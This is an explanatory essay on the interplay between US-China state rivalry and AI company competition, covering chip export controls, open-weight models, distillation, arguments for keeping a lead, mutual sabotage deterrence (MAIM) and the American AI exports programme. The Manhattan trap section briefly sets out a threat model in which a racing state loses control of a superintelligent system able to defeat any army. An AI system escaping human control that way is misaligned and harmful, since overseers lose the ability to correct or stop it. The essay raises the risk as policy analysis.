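# How rivalry between states and competition between companies interact in AI development

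## The two races: companies for markets, states for power

Two contests shape the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Companies compete to build and sell capable AI systems, while governments compete for the military strength, wealth and security that those systems may bring. The United States and China lead both contests, and most of the leading companies are based in one or the other. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes "two barely controlled AI races", one between the two superpowers and the other between about five companies, though he allows that there could be as few as two or as many as a dozen.

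Ferguson argues that only money and physical supply limit either race. The constraints he lists include capital markets, electricity, chipmaking machines and the few hundred engineers at the top of the field, but not regulation in the United States. He overstates this, because export controls (legal restrictions on selling or supplying a technology to certain countries or buyers) are regulation, and he himself traces much of China's lag to chips and machines that it cannot get. He makes a more useful causal claim that if the superpowers competed less fiercely, the companies would have less need to fight each other for dominance. This remains a hypothesis, because he supports it with analogies to the nuclear standoff around 1960 and the Mafia wars of the same years.

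### The competitors

The best-known US developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google and Meta. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes the Chinese side as technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance) and a handful of start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

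All of them depend on a short chain of suppliers. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that developers most want. Factories in Taiwan, above all TSMC's, make nearly all of the most advanced chips, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Huawei and SMIC are the main Chinese chip companies. Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Alibaba own data centres and rent out the computers in them. Commercial ties also link the two countries. Microsoft offers DeepSeek's R1 model to its cloud customers, according to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

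Most of the money for AI development is private, at least in the United States. *Importance of geopolitics in AI development* (Sako, 2026) compares more than $109 billion of US private investment in AI in 2024 with roughly $3.3 billion of federal research funding. The federal figure excludes defence, but an American president who wants faster AI development still has to work mainly through companies. China's government funds energy, chips, laboratories and data more directly, though Sako warns against seeing China as simply state-led, since private firms such as DeepSeek do much of the work.

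Other states matter as suppliers to the United States and China or as customers. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply chips and chipmaking tools, and India, Singapore and Malaysia are among the buyers of US chips. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) describes American pressure on such countries to choose one side's technology, and predicts that many will hedge, as they have for decades.

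Companies and their own governments do not always want the same thing. *GPS-Bench* (2026) had language models play 13 actors in the dispute over the 2022 US chip controls, giving each model its actor's documented record. The simulated political actors favoured expanding the controls, while the simulated chipmakers and laboratories of both countries, the toolmakers, TSMC, the European Union and India converged on the position "calibrate". The simulated Chinese government was content for the controls to stay because it could present them as a mandate for self-reliance. Yet when the actors could commit to joint projects, none of the 77 coalitions they formed included both US and Chinese actors. Because the models draw on what people have written about each actor, the results are more useful as a summary of stated interests than as a forecast.

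### Compute, frontier models, open weights and distillation

*Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train AI models and to run them for users afterwards. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Compute is the part of AI that governments can most easily reach, because chips are physical goods that cross borders. Estimates of the American lead differ widely. 80,000 Hours gives a ratio of roughly 16 to 1, while Australia's Lowy Institute found about 40 to 1 for data-centre capacity and 31 to 1 for AI chips, according to a Syrian news agency report, SANA's *التفوق في الذكاء الاصطناعي.. معركة أمريكية صينية على أسواق المستقبل*. The evidence that America leads is reliable, but no single figure for the size of its lead is. Developers can get around a ban on chip sales by renting chips over a network from a data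 centre in another country, which is called *remote access*. Washington imposed sweeping limits on remote access for China in November 2026, as Miller reports in *The chip war's next battleground*.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given date. 80,000 Hours puts China's best models about six and a half months behind the American ones across dozens of tests. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites estimates that the gap could grow to nine months.

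The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and change the model. Most Chinese developers release their best models this way, while the leading US companies mostly sell access to models on their own servers. The difference matters a lot to states because a company can cut off a customer who uses its model over a network, but nobody can recall weights that a customer has already downloaded. Chinese models accounted for 78 per cent of downloads of US and Chinese models in the third quarter of 2026, by the Lowy Institute's count.

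The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines *distillation* as training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Distillation lets a follower pick up part of a leader's progress without the leader's compute, though the student usually gains particular skills and not the teacher's whole range. SANA notes that the technique is not illegal in itself. The US government objects to organised, undisclosed harvesting of American models' outputs.

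### Three kinds of contest

People use "race" for several different things, and the difference lies in what the winner gets.

| Contest | What drives it | What winning means | What the others keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market competition | Customers choosing on price and quality | Profit and market share, for as long as customers stay | Often a profitable business of their own |
| Development race | An advantage from arriving earlier at a more capable system | Arriving first and holding that advantage | Only what does not depend on arriving first |
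| Arms race | Rival states building up strategic capability mainly in response to each other | Security through superiority or, at the extreme, dominance | Anything from a stalemate to subordination |

One product can be part of all three. In autumn 2026, DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million output tokens (fragments of text) for its V4 Pro model, while Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to a Global Times comparison of price lists. This is market competition because customers can switch, and a developer some months behind can still find buyers. It becomes a development race to the extent that being first matters, for example because a leading model helps its owner build the next one faster.

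*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the extreme case, a race that at most one state can win. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, might lead quickly to systems far beyond human ability, and some writers believe that the first state to own such a system could dominate the world. The paper also reports that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat an attempt to disarm a nuclear power, even with superintelligent help, and that others expect espionage to erase any lead. Whether a lead can last matters to much of the later argument, because states have little reason to race recklessly for a system that rivals can soon copy. But even a false belief in such dominance can do damage, because states that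 fear a first strike may act hastily in a crisis.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited. Sako points out that states own and control nuclear weapons, whereas private companies develop AI and the public partly decides how it is used. Rendall and colleagues add that AI capability is harder to count than planes and missiles, so each side has to guess how much the other has. The race also has no agreed finishing line. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer.

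Discussions of risk often treat competition between companies and rivalry between states as one problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, defines "competitive dynamics" to include both developers and "state-like actors". Grouping them makes sense because both can fall into a *race to the bottom*, in which competitors cut safety precautions to gain an advantage. But the remedies differ, because a government can impose one safety rule on every company in its territory, while no government can impose one on both the United States and China.

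### The channels between states and companies

In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) sort the dealings between states and AI companies into four modes: state action that strengthens companies, state action that constrains them, company action that strengthens states, and company action that undermines states. They define power as either side's ability to influence, constrain or enable what the other does.

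States act on companies through at least five channels.

- **Procurement.** In October 2026 a US government notice told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and to exclude them from purchasing. The order constrains a Chinese company and shields its American rivals from a cheap competitor for federal contracts.
- **Licences.** When Washington required a licence for exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold to China, Nvidia took an inventory charge of several billion dollars, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) recounts.
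- **Subsidy.** The US CHIPS and Science Act supports domestic chipmaking. Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre plan of January 2025, is a different matter, although Singh and Reuel at one point describe it as government investment. President Trump championed it, but the money was to come from OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and other investors.
- **Diplomatic support.** At the Paris AI summit of 2025, US representatives argued against international rules that might hold American companies back. Washington has since made it a priority to export the "AI stack", the layers from chips to applications that a country needs in order to use AI, as Phenomenal World (2025) describes.
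- **Rules.** Trump repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI safety early in his second term, which lightened the load on developers. The European Union went the other way: its Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6 per cent of a platform's annual turnover.

Companies, in turn, give states *capability*. The Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude alongside Palantir's Maven system in its 2026 operations against Iran, according to press reports that Ferguson quotes. He thinks the reports exaggerate AI's contribution but still frighten America's adversaries. Singh and Reuel's example of a company strengthening a state is DeepSeek, whose models have gone into Chinese government services and surveillance systems. Companies also bring in *tax and export revenue*. Singh and Reuel report that the technology industry produced 17.7 per cent of Singapore's national output in 2024. That figure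 measures output rather than tax, but a government with so much at stake will hesitate to impose rules that might drive companies away.

*Lobbying* can strengthen or weaken a state, depending on what the company asks for. Ferguson reports that Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $125 million in about a year. The fund argues that AI rules would hand superiority to China. *Dependence on a supplier* gives a company influence without any lobbying. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) recounts that the board of Nvidia, the main US chip designer, dismissed chief executive Jensen Huang in November 2026 and took him back 11 days later, citing "input from senior levels of the United States government".

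Singh and Reuel's fourth mode, company action that undermines a state, can be unintentional. Their example is Meta, whose platforms Russian operators used to interfere in the 2016 US election. Singh and Reuel concede that they have no measure of power and leave out countermoves. Their scheme also pairs one state with one company and omits the rivals of both, which limits its use for studying how the two races interact. For example, they class chip export controls as state action that constrains companies, which is right for Nvidia. But Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers for compute, calls the same controls "incredibly successful" and wants them tighter, and Huawei gains a customer when DeepSeek, short of American chips, switches to Huawei's.

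### How one race drives or checks the other

Governments link the two races most directly when they help companies develop AI faster. When China's government pays for energy, chips and laboratories, Chinese developers can train stronger models sooner. American officials then see a narrow gap and treat it as a reason to hurry. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Companies can make the same argument to the government. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that OpenAI has opposed certain copyright rules, arguing that they would damage America's prospects against China. Lighter rules may then let companies move faster still, which gives the rival government a new reason to spend. Each step is plausible, but these examples are not enough to establish how strong the whole loop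 is.

A state can also block a profitable sale. In mid-2026 the US government tried to withhold Fable, an Anthropic model, from everyone except American citizens, and for three weeks nobody could use it. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* (2026) reports that the episode led many companies to reconsider relying on a single developer and to try open-weight alternatives. The government put national security ahead of one company's sales, but this gave the company's competitors an opening, so it did not necessarily slow the race.

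Five views dominate the debate over how governments and companies should respond. Advocates of chip controls want the United States and its allies to preserve their lead by limiting China's access to compute, and Anthropic wants to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Advocates of exports reply that a country gains more influence when the rest of the world builds on its chips and models. Critics of the arms-race description hold that the real race to AGI is between mainly American companies, which profit from talk of a Chinese threat. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes one writer who takes this view. Many governments outside the leading pair want *sovereign AI*, meaning capacity that they control or could keep using if a foreign supplier withdrew. Supporters of *pacing* want companies and states to coordinate on developing AI more slowly than they could, so that safety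 work can keep up.

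## The case for keeping a lead by withholding chips

The case for withholding chips rests on four claims. Advanced AI may give decisive military and economic power to the state that builds it first. Compute is the input to AI that a state can most easily deny to a rival. Withholding it lengthens the leader's lead. And a leader that is far enough ahead can slow down for safety work without a rival overtaking it.

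The current case comes mostly from two essays. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the claims about power and safety in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, added the argument about chips in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

### From chips to a lead

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to work like billions of automated scientists who complete decades of military research in a few years. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, yet a US-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could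 give as great a military advantage, and might even defeat nuclear deterrence if better sensors could find hidden submarines and robot factories could produce thousands of missile interceptors. The Gulf War supports his general point about technology, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war is not evidence that such a lead could defeat nuclear deterrence.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a small lead can widen quickly once one side automates AI research, because its AI systems then help to build better ones. Amodei is more cautious. He thinks a temporary lead could become durable, but that it is unclear whether it would.

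Amodei was writing just after DeepSeek had come close to the American frontier, in some respects, at a lower cost. He argued that chips were no less important as a result, because developers spend the savings from better methods on better models. If a new method halves the cost of a model that solves 40 per cent of a set of coding tasks, from $10 million to $5 million, companies will still spend $10 million or more and get a better model. He therefore expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, which he predicted for 2026 or 2027, would still take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars.

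Amodei also does not think that smuggling defeats the controls. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, and some of them had probably been smuggled in. But he argues that smugglers who can hide $1 billion of trade would struggle to hide $10 billion. If China did get millions of chips, both it and the United States would have very powerful AI. He doubts that this balance would last, because China could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a large industrial base. If China did not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. He says he wants to deny China military dominance while letting it share in the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

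Aschenbrenner puts less weight on chips. He calls the controls "a huge deal", but he thought in 2024 that China could make adequate AI chips with older manufacturing methods, at two to three times the cost for the same performance. He expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He also expected Chinese spies to steal American methods, or whole models, unless the laboratories became much more secure. His case therefore depends on secure laboratories as well as chip controls. The controls would still help if a model were stolen, because the thief would need chips to run it.

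Other advocates make a case that doesn't depend on superintelligence. When President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in December 2025, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, objected that compute was America's one definite advantage, since China had comparable talent and models and generated more than twice as much electricity. The Council called the race "existential", but the harms it listed were commercial and military. It argued that with H200s, Chinese companies could train better models and compete with American cloud companies by renting out computing abroad, and that the chips would probably reach the Chinese military too.

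### Which steps need a decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *decisive strategic advantage* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a level of technological and other advantages that would let its holder achieve "complete world domination". An ordinary edge, such as better weapons, faster growth or more bargaining power, is much smaller and leaves a rival able to defend itself.

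In a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates four claims that advocates of racing often treat as one. The claims are that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage, that the United States could build such AI soon enough to justify the investment, that American dominance would be good, and that racing remains America's best option even after its rivals react. A reader can accept the first claim and reject the last. The argument for withholding chips can be split into separate claims in a similar way.

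| Step | If AI can give a decisive advantage | If AI gives only an ordinary edge |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI brings power | The leader could overcome even a nuclear-armed rival | The leader gets better weapons and a richer economy |
| Deny the rival compute | Worth almost any commercial cost | Worth it if the edge outweighs lost sales and retaliation |
| Denial lengthens the lead | A few months could settle the contest for good | The benefit fades as the rival catches up |
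| The lead buys time for safety | The leader cannot safely pause without a long lead | The leader can pause with a short lead, or none, and lose mainly money and influence |

The safety part of the argument therefore depends more than it seems to on the idea of a decisive advantage. If a country that fell six months behind would lose only some exports, it could pause whether or not it had a lead. It would need a long lead to pause for safety only if it feared that falling behind would mean permanent subjugation.

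There are good reasons to doubt that any lead would be decisive. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a lead would be decisive only if AI brought a sudden leap in military capability, because rivals could match gradual gains, and only if it could disable nuclear retaliation. The writer Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely behind any American superintelligence, much as other countries followed the United States to the atomic bomb. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* also describes a sustained, decisive lead as unlikely for either country. Mateusz adds that American superiority did not bring success in Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq. Those wars were fought over who would govern a country, so they give more reason to doubt that the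 United States could spread its values by force than to dismiss the fear of military defeat.

The usual reply is that today's narrow gap is a poor guide to the size of future leads. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a country which fully automated AI research could leap far ahead of a rival that had been only months behind. Nobody has observed this happen, and the main dispute is over how fast it would be. The case for keeping an ordinary lead does not depend on such a leap.

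### Whether the leader would spend the lead

Aschenbrenner says that with a two-month lead over China, the United States would have no margin for safety and would race through the most dangerous period "no holds barred". With a two-year lead, he says, it could "cash in" part of the lead, for example by delaying for six months while researchers checked that they could control their systems, or by moving much of its compute from capability to safety research. Anthropic's target of a 12- to 24-month lead is consistent with this reasoning.

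But several American companies share the lead over China. Suppose that the best American company is two years ahead of its nearest Chinese competitor and two months ahead of its nearest American one. If it stops for six months, China does not catch up, but an American competitor takes first place. Chip controls on China do not prevent this. Amodei himself forecasts that "multiple companies" in the United States will have the millions of chips required, and he does not explain in his essay what would make any of them slow down.

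One way to close the gap is to put the work under a single national project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. A single project could pause without losing ground to a domestic competitor. Katzke and Futerman object that it would also give a rival one target to attack and give very few people enormous power. A less drastic remedy is a safety rule that binds every company in the country, or an agreement among the companies, which Amodei proposed in 2026.

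Either remedy would also need a government willing to use it. Officials who defend chip controls by saying that every month of lead counts would have to give up six of those months on the advice of safety researchers. A lead makes that choice less damaging, but making the case for controls gets officials used to refusing it.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the racers' premises that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that a race is self-defeating on those premises.

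The first danger is war. A state that expects a rival to gain the power to disarm it has a reason to attack first. It might choose a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. In one war game that Rendall and colleagues cite, the runners-up in a race regularly turned to direct military conflict. They think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Aschenbrenner concedes much of this and expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes at the start of the superintelligence era.

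The next danger is that the winner loses control of its AI system. Only very fast progress could produce a decisive advantage, because rivals could keep up with slower progress, and very fast progress leaves the least time to develop methods of control. Losing control would also do the most damage in this case, because the system is assumed to be able to defeat any army. If the winner did keep control, the company, project leader or security agency in charge would have the same advantage over other citizens that the country had over its rivals. That could make a coup in the United States much easier, even though Americans had justified the race as a defence of democracy.

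Rivals might not attack if they had not grasped what ASI meant, but then the United States would have no reason to race them. The United States could try to hide its progress, but Katzke and Futerman think the electricity and construction involved would reveal the project. Otherwise, a rival might hold back because it still expects to win, but that requires a race so close that the leader has no spare months for safety. The most serious problem for the claim that a lead improves safety is that a lead long enough to be useful may also be long enough to provoke an attack.

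Aschenbrenner replies that once it is clear the United States will win, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and to share the technology's peaceful benefits if they accept safety rules and limits on its spread. He thinks they would agree because they would know they could not win. But Washington would be making the offer when its rivals had the most reason to strike and the least reason to trust it, since nothing would hold a dominant power to its promise. Hendrycks and Khoja, who do not oppose competition with China, say that Russia would take no comfort from such American assurances.

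Katzke and Futerman prefer an agreement not to build ASI at all. They model the choice as a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustration, if the payoffs are read in the order that fits their text, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these numbers, a state does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above one in nine. Inspectors would not have to catch every violation to give a state that much confidence.

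The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone, set here at 2. If it were 9, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were above 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, which is the *prisoner's dilemma* that many advocates of racing have in mind. Aschenbrenner believes that a democratic victory would be worth a great deal, so he expects any treaty to collapse as soon as one side sees a chance to break out and win. Katzke and Futerman believe that the winner would probably face war, an uncontrollable system or tyranny. They disagree with him more about the value of winning than about whether states can be trusted.

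Much of the case for chip controls holds despite this objection. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to ASI from the more common American aim of a general technological advantage, which they say need not include such a race. A government can withhold chips for the Atlantic Council's reasons and still agree not to build ASI. But a rival can see only that chips are being withheld and has to guess why.

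### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, starts from the same danger of attack but proposes using it to create stability. It calls its scheme *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. To deter bids for dominance, each power threatens to sabotage any rival project that looks like one. The sabotage would start with covert interference and cyberattacks, with physical strikes on data centres as a last resort.

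Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is realistic because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, most laboratories have weak security, and the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile. They suggest a specific trigger, *intelligence recursion*, which is their term for AI research and development that runs without human researchers. States would discuss such limits in advance, agree on escalation steps, let others verify what their data centres were doing, and avoid fortifying them in ways that looked like preparation for a breakout.

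Critics doubt that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project would deter states as nuclear weapons have. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a missile launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps and a rival may not be able to tell which one matters. Sabotage may also fail, or only delay a project until its owner rebuilds. The target could also threaten to retaliate. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and China's leaders might decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

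Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM works by prevention rather than retaliation, so it does not need a guaranteed second strike, or even proof of who carried out the sabotage. They add that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness, since no rival has taken down the American power grid even though nobody has published the exact point at which a cyberattack on it would bring a military response. They are right that some of the nuclear comparisons miss the point, but they are less convincing on whether a rival could see the danger in time. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours halting the development of superintelligence, argues that recursion could produce it within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies the condition that any version of the scheme must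 meet: outsiders must be able to detect and stop progress at some level before it leads to smarter-than-human systems.

MAIM could also weaken over time. *Against racing to AGI* says it would be good for mutual deterrence to slow both sides, but warns that better security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks useless, leaving states with only missile strikes to threaten. MAIM therefore conflicts with part of the case for keeping a lead, because the laboratory security that Aschenbrenner wants against theft would also protect American projects from the milder forms of sabotage.

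Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative for a country determined to stay ahead. The United States could conceal its progress, fortify its data centres and commit to massive retaliation against any attack on them. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without clear limits. It would keep a decisive American victory possible, which would also give China more reason to act early.

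Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of either disrupting the leading country's project or stealing its models. If chip controls left China as far behind as their advocates hope, China could come to the same conclusion.

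## The case for selling a nation's AI abroad

Advocates of exports also want the United States to stay ahead of China, but they measure the lead by how much of the world runs on each country's technology, rather than by the number of months between the best American and Chinese models. On that measure, the United States can lose its lead by withholding products, because buyers who cannot get American technology may turn to Chinese suppliers.

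David Sacks has said that every month of lead counts, but he has also proposed market share as the test of victory. In 2025 he said the United States would have won if, five years later, the world ran on American chips and models rather than Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's models. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, also wanted to sell to China. In May 2025 he called the US chip controls a failure that had spurred Chinese chipmakers on. He argued that American technology would become the world's standard only if developers everywhere, including in China, built on it. Nvidia stood to profit from such sales, so his forecasts need careful checking, though they may still be right.

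The US government's export programme follows a narrower version of the argument, promoting sales to allies and other third countries but not to China.

### How a sale might bring power

The argument starts with foreign customers' dependence on their supplier. Programmers write much of the software for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, Nvidia's own programming platform. A customer that switches to Huawei's chips has to adapt and retest that software and retrain its engineers, so it tends to buy from Nvidia again. A government that relies on foreign chips for its hospitals or tax office may also be more reluctant to quarrel with the country that supplies them.

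Foreign revenue helps pay for the next generation of products. Designing a chip or training a model costs about the same however many customers use it, so each extra customer spreads the cost. When an American company wins a contract that could have gone to a Chinese one, the Chinese company also has less money for research and fewer developers to improve its software.

These effects differ a lot from one product to another.

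| Product | What makes it hard to leave | Revenue for the seller | What a rival loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Software written for the chips, and equipment that lasts for years | Large, at the time of sale | A contract, if it had chips to deliver |
| Closed model used over a network | Little, if the buyer can send its requests elsewhere | Continuing, while the customer stays | A paying customer |
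| Open-weight model | Very little, since the buyer keeps its copy | Little from the download itself | Possible sales of a paid model |
| Applications in public services | Staff training, stored records and links to other systems | Continuing fees | Often a long contract |

The case is strongest for chips, data centres and applications that officials use every day. It is much weaker for models, even though public discussion of the AI race is mostly about them.

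Dependence gives a supplier power only over what the buyer still needs. Washington cannot easily take back chips it has let a country import, but it can withhold the next generation, repairs or software updates. Using that power weakens it, because customers start to look for alternatives, as they did after the Fable episode. Advocates of exports can answer that the power works best when it isn't used, because customers will avoid disputes that could make them lose their supplier. That is plausible, but it requires the supplier's government to show restraint for years.

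### How the American programme works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. He wanted other countries to adopt American AI, standards and "governance models", and to depend less on technology from America's adversaries. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to create an American AI Exports Program, under which consortia of companies would offer complete AI packages to foreign buyers. Commerce launched the program that October, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Opens Next Phase of AI Export Program, Invites Industry Proposals*. The US government renamed it the American SI Exports Program after Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage.

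Commerce published the detailed rules in April 2026, in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A *pre-set* consortium is a standing team that can supply all five layers of the AI stack:

1. hardware and infrastructure, including chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
2. data pipelines and labelling systems
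3. AI models and systems
4. security for those models and systems
5. applications for particular uses, such as healthcare, farming or government administration

A customer may buy only some of the layers, and the consortium can apply before it has a customer. It needs an "anchor member", an American company that leads the bid and answers to the Commerce Department. It must also include the largest supplier, by value, in each layer.

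The hardware is presumed to meet the programme's US-content test if American manufacturing accounts for at least 51 per cent of its value. The Commerce Department can still reject a package that reaches this threshold, or accept one that falls short, if it thinks doing so serves the national interest. It probably needs this freedom because so much of the hardware comes from Taiwan.

Americans must usually own and control at least 51 per cent of the company that holds a model's intellectual property. As an exception, an American company can include an open-weight model that a foreign company developed, provided the American company installs, secures and supports it. But Commerce will not accept an open-weight model from a developer based in, or controlled from, a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. An American consortium could therefore offer a French open-weight model,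 but not one from DeepSeek.

Commerce also accommodates governments that want local companies involved. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the models or be the main hardware supplier in a package for its own country. Commerce calls such companies "National Champion Enterprises".

Companies submitted 78 applications by the 30 June 2026 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce consults the departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office, then selects every proposal it judges to be in the national interest, rather than scoring the proposals against each other.

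On 16 November it named the first 33 consortia, but some companies lead several of them. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* counts only 19 different anchor companies. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one package, in which the software company Salesforce offers its cloud platform, a subsidiary's data tools, and AI agents that run on its own and other companies' models. A foreign government could buy that package to run its public services without building a large data centre or training a frontier model.

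American commercial diplomats will show the 33 packages to foreign buyers as a "menu". Selected consortia can get introductions to foreign governments, faster reviews of their export licence applications and priority referrals to federal lenders. The International Trade Administration says that selection does not guarantee a licence, a loan, diplomatic support or a sale.

Commerce set 30 November as the opening date for *on-demand* applications, which come from groups of companies that form to pursue a single deal. Each group needs to supply only the layers that its deal requires. *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, the Chinese technology site IT之家's account of Commerce's November release, reports that on-demand groups will get the same kinds of support, and that the US government will help selected consortia deal with approved foreign buyers.

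The same article reports that Commerce was also tightening its controls. A new rule required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and for some shipments to overseas data centres that could serve companies in restricted countries. The two policies complement each other, because when more sales need a licence, companies gain more from a faster review and Washington has more influence over both seller and buyer.

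The Trump administration has also planned a list of "national champions", separate from the foreign "National Champion Enterprises" in the April rules. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'*, relays a Wall Street Journal report of 15 November that the list would include more than two dozen American companies, among them Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The list was meant to help American companies win business against Chinese rivals, again by combining chips, models and other products in packages that are easier to buy.

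### Loans and alliances

Many countries that want AI infrastructure cannot easily pay for it upfront. The order therefore directs federal agencies to offer loans, guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance for selected packages, as far as the law allows. The most important lender is the Export-Import Bank (EXIM), the US government's export credit agency, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods or guarantees their loans from private banks.

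EXIM (2026) launched a scheme for AI exports in May 2026 so that American technology could reach foreign markets "before our competitors can gain ground". Exporters can simply state where their goods come from instead of completing the usual detailed certificates. For exports that Commerce has selected, EXIM will also count some foreign-made parts when it decides how much to finance, which it says can raise its support by roughly a third. This helps sellers whose chips come from Taiwan, but it also means American public credit finances more foreign manufacturing.

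The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* puts the legal limit on EXIM's outstanding loans at $135 billion, of which it was using about $34.1 billion. The remaining $100 billion or so is available for other exports too, and EXIM has to expect repayment. But this lending could help US companies compete with Chinese suppliers, because buyers compare loan terms as well as equipment prices.

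The diplomatic counterpart to these loans is Pax Silica, a US-led group of states that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. According to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and 25 parties had signed by August 2026. The European Commission signed on behalf of the EU in June 2026 (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

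On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists the partners as the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect ports, power supplies and computer networks. The text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), also proposes five working groups, including one on AI adoption in important industries and one on supply chains. Pax Silica therefore both promotes American technology and controls it, since the states that want access also agree to help guard it.

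The United States still decides case by case which chips can go to countries that sign the declaration. Singapore signed at about the time that the Commerce Department extended its licence requirement to chips going there. Qatar also signed, and in the same month the United States agreed to let it import tens of billions of dollars of advanced American chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

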